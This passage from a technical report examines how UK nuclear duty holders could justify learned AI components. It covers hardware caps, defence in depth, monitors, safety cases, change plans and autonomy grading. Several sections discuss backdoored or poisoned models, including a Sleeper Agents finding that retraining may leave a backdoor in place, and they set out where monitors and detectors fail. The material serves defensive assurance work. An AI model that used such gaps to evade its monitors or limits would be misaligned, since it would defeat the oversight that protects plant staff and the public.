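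Full retesting after every urgent patch is unrealistic, because one patch a month, with 299 failure-free tests each time, would require 3,588 leaks a year. If a patch leaves the model's weights alone, the duty holder could instead run the old and new versions on the same recorded images and compare their answers. If 100,000 independent images produce no differences, the duty holder can be 95% confident that the patch changes fewer than one answer in about 33,000 on images of that kind. The images don't need labels, but they should include every available picture of a leak, because the comparison might otherwise miss a change that affects only leaks. Matching answers show only that the patch has preserved the old behaviour, which may not have been good enough.

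ONR and the duty holder could agree in advance which patches qualify for this shorter route. While the site waits for a fix, it could disconnect the camera and go back to a round every shift, but only if it still has enough trained staff.

### The review's mitigations

The 2021 reviewers accepted that building an entire AI platform in-house might be too expensive and impractical. They proposed several ways to limit the risk of using outside products, each of which has weaknesses:

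- **Use data only from trusted sources, and profile them for anything unexpected.** This should catch crude tampering, but a profile of a million images may not reveal 250 bad ones.
- **Develop the model, training process and data in-house where feasible.** This removes some suppliers, but not the open-source libraries underneath or the risk from insiders. For outside suppliers, safety assessors already visit factories and judge their culture, and could examine security on the same visit. The nuclear industry is a small customer for AI companies, however, so some may refuse.
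- **Retrain public models with private data.** This can improve performance on the plant's own images. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that it may leave a backdoor in place, and it can put sensitive information into the model.
- **Keep outside software up to date.** Updates close known holes but can also open new ones. In 2024, an engineer discovered that someone had hidden a backdoor in two new releases of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, so the users who had updated fastest were the ones exposed.
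- **Restrict queries to the model.** This makes extraction harder, but operators need to be able to question a doubtful result. Limits on outside users and bulk queries are easier to justify than limits on the control room.
- **Use diversity and defence in depth.** This is probably the most valuable measure, because it can work even if nobody detects the attack. A separate level gauge can reveal a leak whether the camera missed it because of poisoned data, a manipulated scene or a dirty lens, as long as the attacker cannot tamper with the gauge as well.

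## Limiting and monitoring what the component can do

A separate level gauge can protect a fuel pond from a blind leak camera without making the camera any better. Adelard builds most of its 2026 approach on this idea. It thinks duty holders are very unlikely to gain enough confidence in a learned component itself, so the safety case will mainly have to justify the system around it. For each hazard, it suggests three claims that a duty holder could make:

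- The system tolerates the component's failure, because no output can cause the hazard.
- A failure could cause the hazard, but other equipment or a person prevents it.
- A failure could cause the hazard, but the component removes or reduces more serious risks.

The claim of tolerance is the strongest because it doesn't need a complete list of the ways the component can fail. Adelard doubts that anyone could produce such a list for an opaque model. But it is easy to claim tolerance too quickly. For example, a diagnostic tool with no connection to the shutdown system may still affect safety, because engineers read its reports and act on them.

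### Defence in depth around a learned component

This approach fits the SAPs better than trying to prove a neural network correct. Under EKP.3, ONR expects that if one level of defence in depth fails, the next compensates. Under EKP.2, a failure should make the plant safer or have no significant effect. If it makes the plant less safe, conditions should worsen only slowly. EKP.5 ranks safety measures, with passive features first, then automatic equipment, manually started equipment, administrative controls and mitigation. For example, a pipe too narrow to carry a dangerous flow ranks above a program that detects such a flow.

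Suppose a learned optimiser adjusts the flow of cooling water for a fuel pond to save electricity. The five levels might look like this:

| Level | Aim | At the pond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | A large volume of water that warms slowly; pumps with spare capacity |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Limits on the flow the optimiser can request; a temperature alarm |
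| 3 | Control faults that the design allows for | A separate cooling system that starts when the water gets too warm |
| 4 | Control severe conditions | Connections for pumping in water from outside |
| 5 | Limit the consequences of a release | Emergency response on and off the site |

The levels protect the pond only if the optimiser cannot defeat several of them at once. If the optimiser and the separate cooling system use the same thermometer, drift in that thermometer could give both a wrong temperature. ONR's guidance on ESS.18 says that safety systems should share no equipment or services with other systems. A device that stops a failure from spreading to higher-class equipment should also belong to the higher class. A limiter that protects Class 2 equipment from a Class 3 optimiser should therefore be Class 2, and it would be hard to justify running it as code on the optimiser's computer.

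The component's reliability still matters when the barriers are good. If a conventional controller requests a dangerous flow once in ten years and the limiter fails on one demand in a thousand, a dangerous request gets through about once in 10,000 years. If a learned controller makes such a request every week, one gets through about once in 19 years. Under ESR.10, control-system faults should not place excessive demands on safety systems or take them beyond their capability. ONR also wants analysts to treat major spurious failures of complex control systems as initiating faults, which for a learned controller means assuming that it will sometimes request the most dangerous action it can.

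### The operational envelope and the two regions around it

Adelard uses three terms for the conditions in which a system may operate. The *safe region* contains the conditions in which the system remains safe, according to the hazard analysis. The *effective region* contains the conditions in which the supplier has shown, by specification and testing, that the system performs its function. The *operational envelope* is the range of conditions expected in normal use, and it should lie inside both regions.

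Safety and effectiveness are separate properties. A transport robot that never moves is safe but not effective, while one that delivers its loads on time may still be unsafe because it cannot see certain obstacles.

The effective region is usually harder to define than the safe region, because a trained model can give bad answers in the middle of a range where it mostly works. The safe region depends more on physics, and engineers can often calculate it without knowing anything about the model, so it makes sense to base the firm limits on the safe region and treat the effective region as an estimate.

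A limit also has to leave time to act. If the pond warms by 0.5°C an hour after a loss of cooling and staff need four hours to restore the flow, the alarm has to sound at least 2°C below the maximum safe temperature. The margin has to be larger still to allow for uncertainty in the thermometer and the calculation.

### A capped coolant flow

Suppose the optimiser proposes a new flow every minute, and conventional hardware keeps the set-point between 40 and 60 litres a second. The hardware reduces a proposed flow of 75 to 60 and raises a proposed flow of 10 to 40. Engineers have shown by conventional analysis that 40 is enough to cool the pond on the hottest day with its maximum fuel load, and that 60 does not damage the pipes.

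This proves that no single set-point from the optimiser can overheat the pond or damage the pipes, provided the hardware works. The proof holds even if the training data were poor, the sensors have drifted or an attacker has planted a backdoor. The duty holder also doesn't need a probability of failure on demand for the optimiser, which is useful because the optimiser is so hard to assess.

The proof has some gaps that are easy to miss:

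- **The command is not the flow.** A blocked filter could reduce the flow to 25 while the set-point stays at 40. ONR's guidance on ESS.5 recommends measuring coolant flow directly, not inferring it from the power supplied to a pump or valve.
- **Safe values can be unsafe together.** If the optimiser also controls a second setting, such as the temperature of the incoming water, a low flow of warm water might overheat the pond even though each setting is within its own range. Adelard accepts this kind of argument only if every possible combination is safe.
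- **Safe values can be unsafe in sequence.** Adelard warns that a learned controller may be oversensitive to noise and oscillate when its inputs are almost constant. An optimiser that jumped between 40 and 60 every minute would stay within the cap while it wore out the valve. ESR.9 calls for control that is stable as well as timely and reliable.

The hardware could also limit changes in flow to one litre per second each minute, so that going from 40 to 60 takes 20 minutes. Even then, the optimiser could raise and lower the flow about 13,000 times a year. The engineers would have to show that the valve can withstand this or add a stricter limit.

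Adelard points out that a random number generator would pass the same test. If every flow from 40 to 60 is safe, it is safe to pick one at random. The cap shows that the risk from the optimiser is tolerable, but not that the optimiser is useful. The duty holder still has to show, as part of the ALARP argument, that the optimiser is better than a conventional alternative, such as a fixed flow of 50.

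An inspector could check any claim of tolerance by asking whether the argument would still work if a random number generator replaced the component. If it would not, the argument relies on the component behaving well, and the duty holder needs evidence that it does. Random numbers are a fairly weak test, though. A generator would average about 50 and would almost never stay near 40 for a whole day, but an optimiser designed to save electricity might stay there all summer. The analysis should therefore assume the worst sequence of allowed values.

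### Three kinds of monitor

Many components cannot be made safe with a simple cap. A leak-detection camera, for example, has only two possible outputs, "leak" and "no leak", and both have to be available. In such cases, the duty holder needs a way to detect when the component is likely to be wrong. ONR's 2021 review notes that aircraft, railways and nuclear plants already use simple monitors to limit reliance on complex equipment. Adelard divides monitors for machine-learning components into three kinds, by whether they monitor the inputs, the internal state or the outputs.

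*Environment monitors* check that the inputs are within the operating domain. At the pond, a light meter could switch on extra lamps or alert the control room to send someone to look. A brightness limit is easy to check, but it can miss other things that matter in an image, such as steam, glare or a shadow across one pipe. The operator could restrict the component to inputs almost identical to those in its tests, but would then lose much of the benefit of its ability to generalise. Adelard also suggests adapting the surroundings, for example by installing better lighting. This is probably the best option for fixed cameras, because the duty holder can test a lamp much more easily than a program that checks whether an image is suitable.

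*Health monitors* check for signs of trouble inside the component, usually using a confidence score. An image with a low score might go to a specialist. The score can come from an extra output learned during training, the strength of the network's main output, or how much its answer changes when the input changes slightly.

A typical classifier calculates its confidence in answer *i* from internal scores *z* as

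exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

If a weld classifier gives "crack" a score of 6 and "sound" a score of 2, its confidence in a crack is 98.2%. Doubling both scores leaves the answer the same but raises the confidence to 99.97%. The formula always divides 100% among the available answers, so the classifier would label even a photograph of a cat as a crack or a sound weld, and might do so with high confidence. Developers can adjust the scores so that the confidences match the results on test data, but, as with the leak detector trained on extra leaks, the confidences may be badly wrong in service. Adelard also rules out treating them as probabilities in reliability calculations. They can still help decide which images a specialist examines first.

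*Behaviour monitors* check the component's outputs. They might reject a reported crack longer than the weld that contains it, hold a valve within its range, or stop a robot at the edge of a permitted area. They are the easiest kind of monitor to build from conventional parts, but they cannot detect a wrong answer within the limits, such as a false report of "no leak".

Tighter limits catch more errors but leave less for the component to do. In a simple cooling loop, the power needed for pumping rises roughly with the cube of the flow. Lowering the flow from 50 to 40 litres a second saves about 49% of that power. If the engineers narrow the permitted range to between 49 and 51, the optimiser can save at most about 6%, which may not justify the cost of assessing it.

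Monitors also make mistakes. A monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of the optimiser's proposals would intervene about 14 times a day. Adelard warns that spurious trips can cancel the benefit of a learned component, and that a good but unconventional plan may look like a failure. Some behaviour may be so complex that only another AI model can monitor it, and the duty holder must then justify two learned components. A simpler or human-readable model would reduce that work.

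### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is an attempt to build an environment monitor for inputs that simple limits can't describe. A program scores how familiar each input looks and rejects it if the score falls below a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that the detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, which would be 50% if it were guessing.

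A detector's results depend heavily on which unfamiliar images are used to test it. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) separates "near" cases, which resemble the training data but belong to new classes, from "far" cases with very different content, such as handwritten digits shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), the same detector achieved an AUROC of 99.63% on one set of unfamiliar images and 80.60% on another, and a supplier could truthfully quote either figure.

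Detectors still struggle with near cases, which are unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), six common detectors accepted between 54% and 58% of near images as familiar at the usual threshold. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, built from 655 images that people had put in the wrong class of a well-known data set. One showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". Every combination of classifier and detector accepted at least 51% of these images. Among classifiers trained on the data set's own labels, the best accepted 64.4%.

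Progress seems to be slow. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) reported in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* that their method improved on earlier ones by 1.63% in average AUROC and by 2.30% in the share of unfamiliar images accepted.

These tests mostly use everyday objects, and Rozumnyi and colleagues chose images that had already misled people, so the figures do not predict performance on welds. But a new type of crack that looks much like a known one is a near case, and a weld inspector would want the detector to catch it. The usual threshold also rejects one familiar image in twenty, so at 500 images an hour, a specialist would have to examine 25 familiar images each hour as well as any unusual ones.

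Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs, because every method assumes the training data match the data in service, and improving detection sometimes makes the component's answers less accurate. It recommends more robust models and a thorough analysis of what happens when an unfamiliar input goes undetected. The recent figures support this advice. A detector may be worth installing to catch a blocked lens or a camera pointing at the wall, but the duty holder should not claim any reduction in risk for inputs that differ only slightly from the training data unless it has measured one on its own plant.

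### Fallback when there is no substitute

A monitor is useful only if something sensible happens after it intervenes. With conventional equipment, a second system often takes over. Adelard expects this to be rare for a learned component, because a duty holder with a conventional alternative would usually have chosen it. Where such an alternative exists, it makes the learned component safer to use but harder to justify.

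The fallback doesn't have to do the whole job, however. If the pond's optimiser fails, a simple controller can hold the flow at 50 litres a second, which wastes some electricity but keeps the fuel cool. A robot that loses its camera might continue slowly using another sensor, or stop. For the leak camera, the fallback is the manual rounds already described.

According to ONR's 2021 review, monitors are most powerful where the system has a safe state to move to. Which state is safe depends on the task. Stopping is usually safe for an empty robot on a level floor, but perhaps not for one holding a waste drum above other drums, and stopping the pond's cooling pumps would make matters worse. The duty holder needs to choose a fallback for each situation and test the switch to it.

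Under ESS.21, safety systems should avoid complexity, fail safely and reveal internal faults as they occur. The same principle is useful for the optimiser. If its computer freezes while requesting 47 litres a second, the request looks normal and could stay in place for weeks. A conventional timer could switch to the fixed flow when no new request arrives for five minutes. The timer would not detect bad requests that arrived on time, so the cap is still necessary.

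The 2021 review also describes the reverse arrangement, in which conventional equipment handles normal operation and a learned component takes over for difficult tasks, such as a dangerous aircraft manoeuvre. This looks like a poor fit for nuclear protection, because the component would have the most authority during rare faults, when it has the least relevant training data and there is the least time to correct it.

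### Checking each proposal before use

For some tasks, a better approach is to have a conventional program check a learned component's proposal before anyone acts on it. Adelard gives two examples, modelling an AI-generated design and testing a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a computer model of the plant. This works when a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. For instance, a learned program might propose ways to arrange heat-generating waste packages in a store, and an established physics program could calculate the temperatures for each arrangement.

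The component can then fail very often and still be useful. If only one proposal in twenty is acceptable, there is a 99.4% chance of finding at least one among 100 independent proposals. The safety case depends mainly on the physics program, which engineers can assess by established methods.

But repeated attempts also give the checker more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts one bad proposal in a thousand, there is about a 9% chance that at least one of the 95 bad proposals gets through. The risk may be higher if the component is searching for the best-scoring arrangement, because an error in the physics program can give a bad arrangement an excellent score. A second program, based on different methods, should therefore check the winning proposal. The extra work is reasonable for a store layout that people will use for years.

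In real-time control, the check has to finish before conditions change. The pond warms slowly, so a conventional model could predict its temperature over the next day at each proposed flow and reject any that would make the water too warm. On a cold day with little fuel in the pond, this check might safely accept 30 litres a second, which the fixed cap would rule out because it has to allow for the hottest day. This recovers some of the benefit lost to tight limits, but the pond's safety would then depend on the model and its measurements of the heat load. The duty holder could also keep a fixed minimum flow in hardware, high enough to give staff time to respond if the model is wrong.

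## Arguing that the risk is justified, and keeping the argument valid

Limits and monitors can stop a learned component from causing harm, but the duty holder still has to explain in its safety case why it wants to use one. Under SC.4, a safety case should state explicitly why risks are ALARP. ONR expects the duty holder to document every option it considered for preventing or reducing the risk, and to give evidence for the criteria it used to choose between them. The duty holder may discard an option only if it is less effective than the chosen one or grossly disproportionate.

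Where a safety system cannot be as simple as ESS.21 calls for, the safety case should include a comprehensive examination of the scientific and technical issues, a review of precedents, an independent third-party assessment and periodic reviews of new developments. ONR's 2021 review concluded that the duty holder will very likely have to show that machine learning is necessary. The duty holder would have to justify its choice of technique and explain why nothing simpler could do the same job.

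"Necessary" is a slightly stricter test than the principles set. ESS.21 covers safety systems, while most proposed uses are safety-related or advisory. SC.4 allows a complex option that is more effective than a simple one. A fairer test is whether a simpler option would be at least as safe without costing grossly more.

A lower price is therefore a weak argument for machine learning. ONR's guide to ALARP counts money, time and trouble as costs, but ignores whether the duty holder can afford them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, describes its guidelines in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*. They require the disproportion to be gross and suggest looking at comparable cases, but do not define "gross". In evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry in the 1980s, HSE suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers, and between two and ten for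 risks to the public. Suppose a conventional system costs £250,000 more than a learned one and provides extra safety for workers worth £100,000. The ratio is 2.5, so the duty holder would probably still have to buy the conventional system.

ONR also warns against using a safety case to justify a decision already made. A site does this if it buys a classifier and then asks its engineers to show why it needs one, so an inspector could reasonably ask when the duty holder compared the options.

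### What each claim needs

The three claims that Adelard allows for each hazard need quite different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is tolerable | The complete range of outputs, with an analysis showing that all of them are safe | An overlooked route from the output to a safety function |
| Failure is caught | A measured detection rate, enough time to act, and a tested way to reach a safe state | Wrong answers that look plausible |
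| Benefit outweighs the risk | Measured performance of the component and of whatever it replaces, and the consequences of its failures | Failures that nobody has thought of |

A single safety case will usually combine several kinds of argument. For an inspection robot, the duty holder might tolerate collisions because the robot is too light to damage a pipe, use a conventional cut-out to protect against an overheating battery, and accept some missed defects because the robot keeps people out of a radiation area. Adelard allows the benefit argument only if the risk is already tolerable, however large the benefit.

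Adelard divides the possible benefits into new functions, better performance and automation. New functions offer the most benefit but are the hardest to check, because neither an operator nor a conventional program can tell whether the answer is right. Where a conventional system already does the job, Adelard thinks a marginal improvement on some inputs is unlikely to justify a component that brings significant new ways to fail. Automating dangerous work looks like the most promising case, because the duty holder can measure the danger it removes without trusting the component.

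### A robot in place of inspectors

Every figure in this example is illustrative. Two inspectors enter a gallery of pipes each month, and each receives 0.25 millisieverts (mSv) of radiation per visit, for a combined 6 person-mSv a year. Two serious defects appear each year. One in twenty unnoticed defects causes a leak, and the workers who clean up a leak receive a combined 100 person-mSv.

A robot could do the monthly round instead, and setting it up would give workers a collective dose of 0.02 person-mSv. If it gets stuck, two people have to go further in and stay longer to recover it, receiving 2 mSv each. The inspectors then have to do that month's round themselves.

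| Option | Rounds on which the robot gets stuck | Dose from inspection and recovery | Serious defects missed | Expected dose from leaks | Total (person-mSv a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors go in | None | 6.0 | 10% | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Self-driving robot; a specialist sees only the pictures a classifier flags | 8% | 4.6 | 15% | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Remote-controlled robot; a specialist reads every picture | 5% | 2.9 | 12% | 1.2 | 4.1 |
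| Remote-controlled robot; a specialist reads every picture, then sees the classifier's answer | 5% | 2.9 | 8% | 0.8 | 3.7 |

Most of the dose reduction comes from keeping people out of the gallery, which a remote-controlled robot does without machine learning. The classifier is worth having here only as a second reader, where it cuts the dose by another 0.4 person-mSv a year. SC.4's requirement for a full list of options matters so much for AI because a duty holder that compared only the top two rows would conclude that AI reduces the risk, and would miss that the robot alone achieves most of the reduction.

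The comparison also depends on the dose workers would receive cleaning up a leak. If that exceeded about 290 person-mSv, the self-driving robot would be worse than the inspectors. Even without counting leaks, the robot would add more dose than it saved if it got stuck on more than about one round in nine. Adelard warns that if a failure or the recovery from it is far more hazardous than the original task, the duty holder would need so much confidence in the component that it probably couldn't justify using it. Adding a cable to winch the robot out might strengthen this safety case more than improving the navigation program.

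Adding up the risks can obscure who bears them. An inspector who does all twelve rounds receives 3 mSv a year. In about one year in four, the self-driving robot would get stuck at least twice, and anyone who went in each time would receive at least 4 mSv. A leak might also affect people outside the site, who gain nothing from the lower dose to inspectors. HSE asks for both individual and societal risk to be considered, with individual risk judged for a hypothetical person at greatest risk. The duty holder should therefore report these results separately as well as adding them up.

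### Finding hazards in the whole system

The comparison includes only the failures that somebody has identified, so Adelard wants the hazard analysis to cover the whole AI-modulated system, including suppliers and outside computing services.

It divides the work into four phases. The team first defines the system's boundary, then draws several models of the system. A supply chain map might show that robot updates pass through an outside cloud service, while a task analysis might show that nobody is assigned to clean the lens. The team next challenges each model with guide words. Finally, it decides which risks to accept and what should trigger a new analysis.

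For flows of data, ordinary guide words such as "more" and "less" work well, but they are less likely to uncover problems such as misplaced trust. Adelard recommends research to build a catalogue of characteristic AI faults, which it calls "pathologies", with guide words to match. It separates each fault from its causes and from the symptoms that people could observe. For the gallery robot, a few entries might look like this:

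| Fault | Possible cause | Symptom | Prompt for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cue | Inspectors had chalked the defects in the training pictures | Possibly none | What else do the pictures of defects have in common? |
| Data drift | Radiation slowly darkens the lens | Fewer reported defects | What if the pictures change gradually? |
| Hallucination | A language model writes the inspection report | A measurement that matches no picture | What if the report adds something? |
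| Too much trust | Months of correct answers | Specialists approve pictures faster | Who would disagree with the classifier, and when did they last do so? |

The faults depend on the technology. For example, a classifier can be consistently biased towards a wrong answer because it relies on the wrong features, but it does not hallucinate.

A catalogue would help teams with little experience of AI, but it would mostly contain faults already seen, probably in other industries. Any list of hazards for an opaque model is unlikely to be complete, so the analysis should include the conditions for reopening it, such as a report of a new kind of fault at another site.

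### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases are often organised into claims, arguments and evidence. The claim might be that the classifier finds at least 85% of serious defects in the gallery. The evidence might be a blind trial on metal samples with known flaws. The argument explains why success on those samples supports a claim about the gallery, perhaps because the metal, the camera and the types of flaw are the same.

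The 2021 reviewers observed that a case for AI might be structured much like a conventional one. The evidence and the reasoning are the difficult parts. The reviewers wanted a case for an autonomous system to explain at least what the system is, where it will work, how much trust it needs, whether it deserves that trust at first, and whether it will continue to deserve it as its surroundings and the threats to it change.

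The most serious criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, and so tend to find evidence that it is. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. Those preparing it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A supplier whose classifier already works in hundreds of factories could easily encourage the same assumption.

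Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, argued in 2011 that this confirmation bias is built into the method, and that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. She also found little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Other critics doubt that anyone can measure how convincing a case is. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway showed in 2017 that published methods for calculating confidence in such arguments can give implausible results.

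Defenders reply that these are mostly faults of bad safety cases. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and more useful, not abolished. The SAPs also contain some protection against these faults. Under SC.5, a safety case should identify optimism and uncertainty as well as strengths. Under SC.1, the duty holder should design the process for producing safety cases as carefully as a highly reliable engineered system, with independent review and defences against commercial pressure. ONR also states that producing a safety case does not in itself make a plant safe. The reply is reasonable but does not answer Leveson's point about evidence, and a biased author can more easily go wrong when the component is opaque.

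### Searching for reasons to doubt

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, responds more directly to the problem of bias. The 2021 reviewers recommended it, though Bloomfield was one of them. Bloomfield and Rushby want the people writing a case to look deliberately for *defeaters*, which are reasons why the case might be wrong. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself, as when the classifier misses a large crack during a trial. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. For instance, the trial samples might have come from the same workshop as the training samples. Someone may also write a counter-case, which makes the strongest possible argument that the system is unsafe.

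The method separates steps that follow by logic from those that rest on judgement. If the robot photographs every weld on a complete list, it follows that no weld is left out. The claim that a result on test samples will hold in the gallery rests on judgement and deserves most of the scrutiny.

Evidence also has to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. Suppose a good classifier would pass a test on familiar welds 98% of the time and a poor one 90%. If an assessor starts out undecided, a pass raises the chance that the classifier is good from 50% to only 52%. If a good classifier would pass a blind trial 90% of the time and a poor one 20%, a pass raises the chance to 82%. These percentages are invented. Such a calculation is useful for comparing two tests, but Graydon and Holloway's results are a good reason not to use it as a measure of confidence in a safety case.

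Bloomfield and Rushby say the search for defeaters should continue until the team is confident that no credible new information would change the case's conclusion. That standard is hard to meet for a large neural network, since somebody may always discover another misleading cue. It is easier to meet for a claim about hardware that limits the network's output, which is another reason to rest the case on that limit. Assurance 2.0 helps a team structure its argument but doesn't supply missing evidence. A team that wants a particular answer can still list only the defeaters it knows how to dismiss, so somebody independent of the project should write the counter-case.

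### When something changes

Under SC.7, the duty holder should keep a safety case up to date as the plant, its surroundings and the available knowledge change. ONR normally expects an interim review every few years and a full periodic review at least every ten years. A component retrained monthly would go through 120 versions between full reviews, so its duty holder could not rely on the normal timetable.

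Retraining can change any of the component's answers, so it invalidates the earlier tests. Adelard warns that the new version may make new kinds of error, which would invalidate the hazard analysis too. Specialists who had learned the old classifier's weaknesses would then be watching for the wrong mistakes, and a monitor tuned to the old version's outputs might need new thresholds.

A component can also lose its justification without changing. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that recommendations after the regulators' first trial of AI with industry included assuming that existing training data are no longer adequate when a system moves to a new operation or phase, and providing a hazard analysis for each way of deploying it. Moving the gallery robot to a waste store would therefore mean making much of the case again.

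Developers can reduce this work by training the component on a wider range of data. Adelard notes that such a component may be less accurate at first than one trained on a narrow range, but may stay accurate for longer because it is less exposed to drift. Adelard also advises duty holders to consider during development whether they will have the resources to maintain the justification, which may be feasible only for systems that will rarely change.

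### Components that keep learning

Continuous learning is a much harder problem than replacing a pre-trained model. Staff can replace a model under the strict administrative control that ESS.15 requires for safety systems, but continuous learning changes a model's logic without anyone's approval. The 2021 reviewers suggested that the simplest solution may be not to allow components that learn this way.

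Adelard reaches nearly the same conclusion for other systems, because nobody can predict how new inputs will change the component. Even a small risk from each update accumulates. If each nightly update had a one in a thousand chance of making the component unacceptable, the chance of at least one bad update in a year would be about 31%. Testers could not run a full set of tests every night to find the bad update.

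Adelard makes an exception for applications that can tolerate any future behaviour from the component. The pond optimiser, with its capped flow, might qualify if engineers have shown that every permitted sequence of flows is safe. It could then learn continuously without endangering the fuel, though the duty holder would have to check each month that it still used less electricity than a fixed flow. For most other components, it is better to collect new data continuously but release new versions only occasionally, after testing.

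### Change plans for medical devices

American regulation of medical devices offers a way to agree such releases in advance. Since a 2022 change in the law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. In 2023 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles for these plans, including that they be focused and bounded.

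The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides a plan into three parts. For the gallery's classifier, they might contain the following:

- **Description of modifications.** The developers may retrain the classifier once a year on new pictures from the same gallery and type of camera. A new camera or a new kind of defect falls outside the plan.
- **Modification protocol.** It fixes in advance how they will collect data, retrain, test and install the new version, and what score it must reach. It also says how staff will restore the old version.
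- **Impact assessment.** It examines what each change could make worse, such as the detection of small cracks, and how the tests would reveal it.

A similar plan could probably work within existing British rules. Condition 22 of the site licence requires arrangements for controlling modifications, and ONR could assess the plan as part of the safety case. The plan would also be consistent with ESS.15 if staff installed each version under strict control. The FDA allows plans to include automatic updates, which would be much harder to reconcile with ESS.15.

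The acceptance test should compare every version with the original. If each version may instead be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate by ten points. The test should also set a separate requirement for each size and type of defect, because an improvement on common defects could otherwise conceal a loss on dangerous ones.

Lack of data is a bigger obstacle. A hospital may see hundreds of new cases a month, but the gallery produces two serious defects a year. Suppose the duty holder makes 60 fresh test flaws for each release and requires the classifier to find 51 of them, or 85%. A version with a true detection rate of 80% would pass about one time in five, while one with a true rate of exactly 85% would fail about four times in ten. Larger tests would separate the two more reliably, but the duty holder would have to pay for them at every release.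 That is a good reason to retrain only when drift or a known weakness makes it worthwhile.

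## Grading scrutiny by autonomy and consequence

A site cannot, and should not have to, apply the same blind trials, counter-cases and change plans to its document search tool, its weld classifier and its pond optimiser. ONR already expects more evidence for equipment in a higher safety class, which reflects the equipment's role in safety. For a learned component, it also matters whether an output takes effect directly or only after somebody has looked at it.

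Suppose one version of the pond optimiser recommends a flow and another sets the flow itself. A wrong flow has the same consequences in both cases, so both versions could be in the same class. If one output in 100 is wrong and the operator catches nine in ten wrong recommendations, the advisory version causes a wrong flow once in 1,000 outputs and the automatic one once in 100. The difference would matter less for a conventional controller, because engineers could use its design to show that wrong outputs are rare. ONR's 2021 review therefore proposed grading learned components by criticality and autonomy together.

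### The grid of assurance challenge levels

The reviewers combined three degrees of criticality with three of autonomy and gave each combination an assurance challenge level, from 1 (easiest) to 4 (hardest). The table shows the levels with their examples.

| Criticality | Advice only | Advice and supervised action | Full automation for part of a mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1: video with added details about personnel | 2: no example | 3: exploratory rover |
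| Medium | 2: alerts about unusual behaviour in process vessels | 3: software that chooses which video an operator sees | 4: crane that detects objects by itself |
| High | 3: alarm for possible faults in the reactor core | 4: control system that needs approval for key decisions | 4: protection system that acts alone |

In the grid, each step up in criticality or autonomy adds one level, up to a maximum of 4. The reviewers gave no argument for weighting the two factors equally. This weighting gives an exploratory rover the same level as an alarm for faults in the core. The reviewers called the grid illustrative and left open how to measure criticality. They did not say what evidence each level requires, although they wanted the necessary degree of understanding to depend on the same two factors.

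Most current uses belong on the left of the grid. A document search tool like the one the reactor developer TerraPower presented at an American regulatory meeting would be level 1. Predictive maintenance would be level 1 or 2, depending on the equipment. The ultrasonic inspection at Ringhals is harder to place. If inspecting the reactor vessel counts as highly critical, it would be level 3 where analysts examine all the data, and arguably level 4 where they see only what the model flags. The robot that surveyed a former laboratory at Sellafield would be level 3, like the rover. That may be too strict or too lenient, because the grid leaves out how dangerous it would be to recover the robot.

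### Four levels of autonomy

In its 2026 characterisation report, Adelard replaced the three degrees of autonomy with four levels: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy.

At the information level, a tool retrieves documents or combines plant data, and the operator interprets the result. The operator can often check a suspicious value against another source, but may not notice that something is missing. At the advice level, the tool suggests an action that the operator has to review and actively accept. Adelard includes predictive maintenance at this level, as well as AI that helps design systems or write documents. Advice is harder to check than information because the operator has to judge the reasons for it.

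Under limited control, the component can act without authorisation, but only within a narrow scope, such as controlling one actuator or changing one setting up to a fixed limit. An operator can still intervene. The component may be complicated inside. For example, an access system might combine facial recognition with other sensors, but it can only admit someone or refuse entry.

A fully autonomous component plans sequences of actions that affect several connected systems. Its developers can specify only goals to reach and states to avoid, and they can easily forget an exception that would be obvious to a person. Nobody can list all the possible sequences, so a monitor can usually react only after the plant has entered an unsafe state. Adelard expects that, unless assurance improves significantly, full autonomy will suit only applications where every possible behaviour is safe, such as a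 robot in an enclosed space.

These levels are more useful than the 2021 columns because they reflect how much a component can do as well as who supervises it. The pond optimiser with a hardware cap falls under limited control even if the operator rarely looks at it. Some systems will span several levels. An AI agent might answer questions, recommend maintenance and adjust a setting, so the duty holder would have to address the problems of all three levels.

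### Consequence and detectability

Adelard's route map rates the risk from autonomy as low for information and advice, medium for limited control and high for full autonomy. These are relative ratings for control and instrumentation systems. A second set of ratings covers the consequences of failure and whether anyone would notice it:

| Effect of failure on safety functions | Detectable failure | Undetectable failure |
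|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Low |
| Minor | Low | Medium |
| Significant | Medium | High |

A failure is detectable if a conventional monitor or a person would probably notice it immediately or soon afterwards. It is undetectable if finding it would take in-depth analysis or the output is wrong but plausible. A weld classifier whose missed cracks have a minor effect would therefore be rated medium, although its autonomy is low. The 2021 grid does not distinguish between detectable and undetectable failures.

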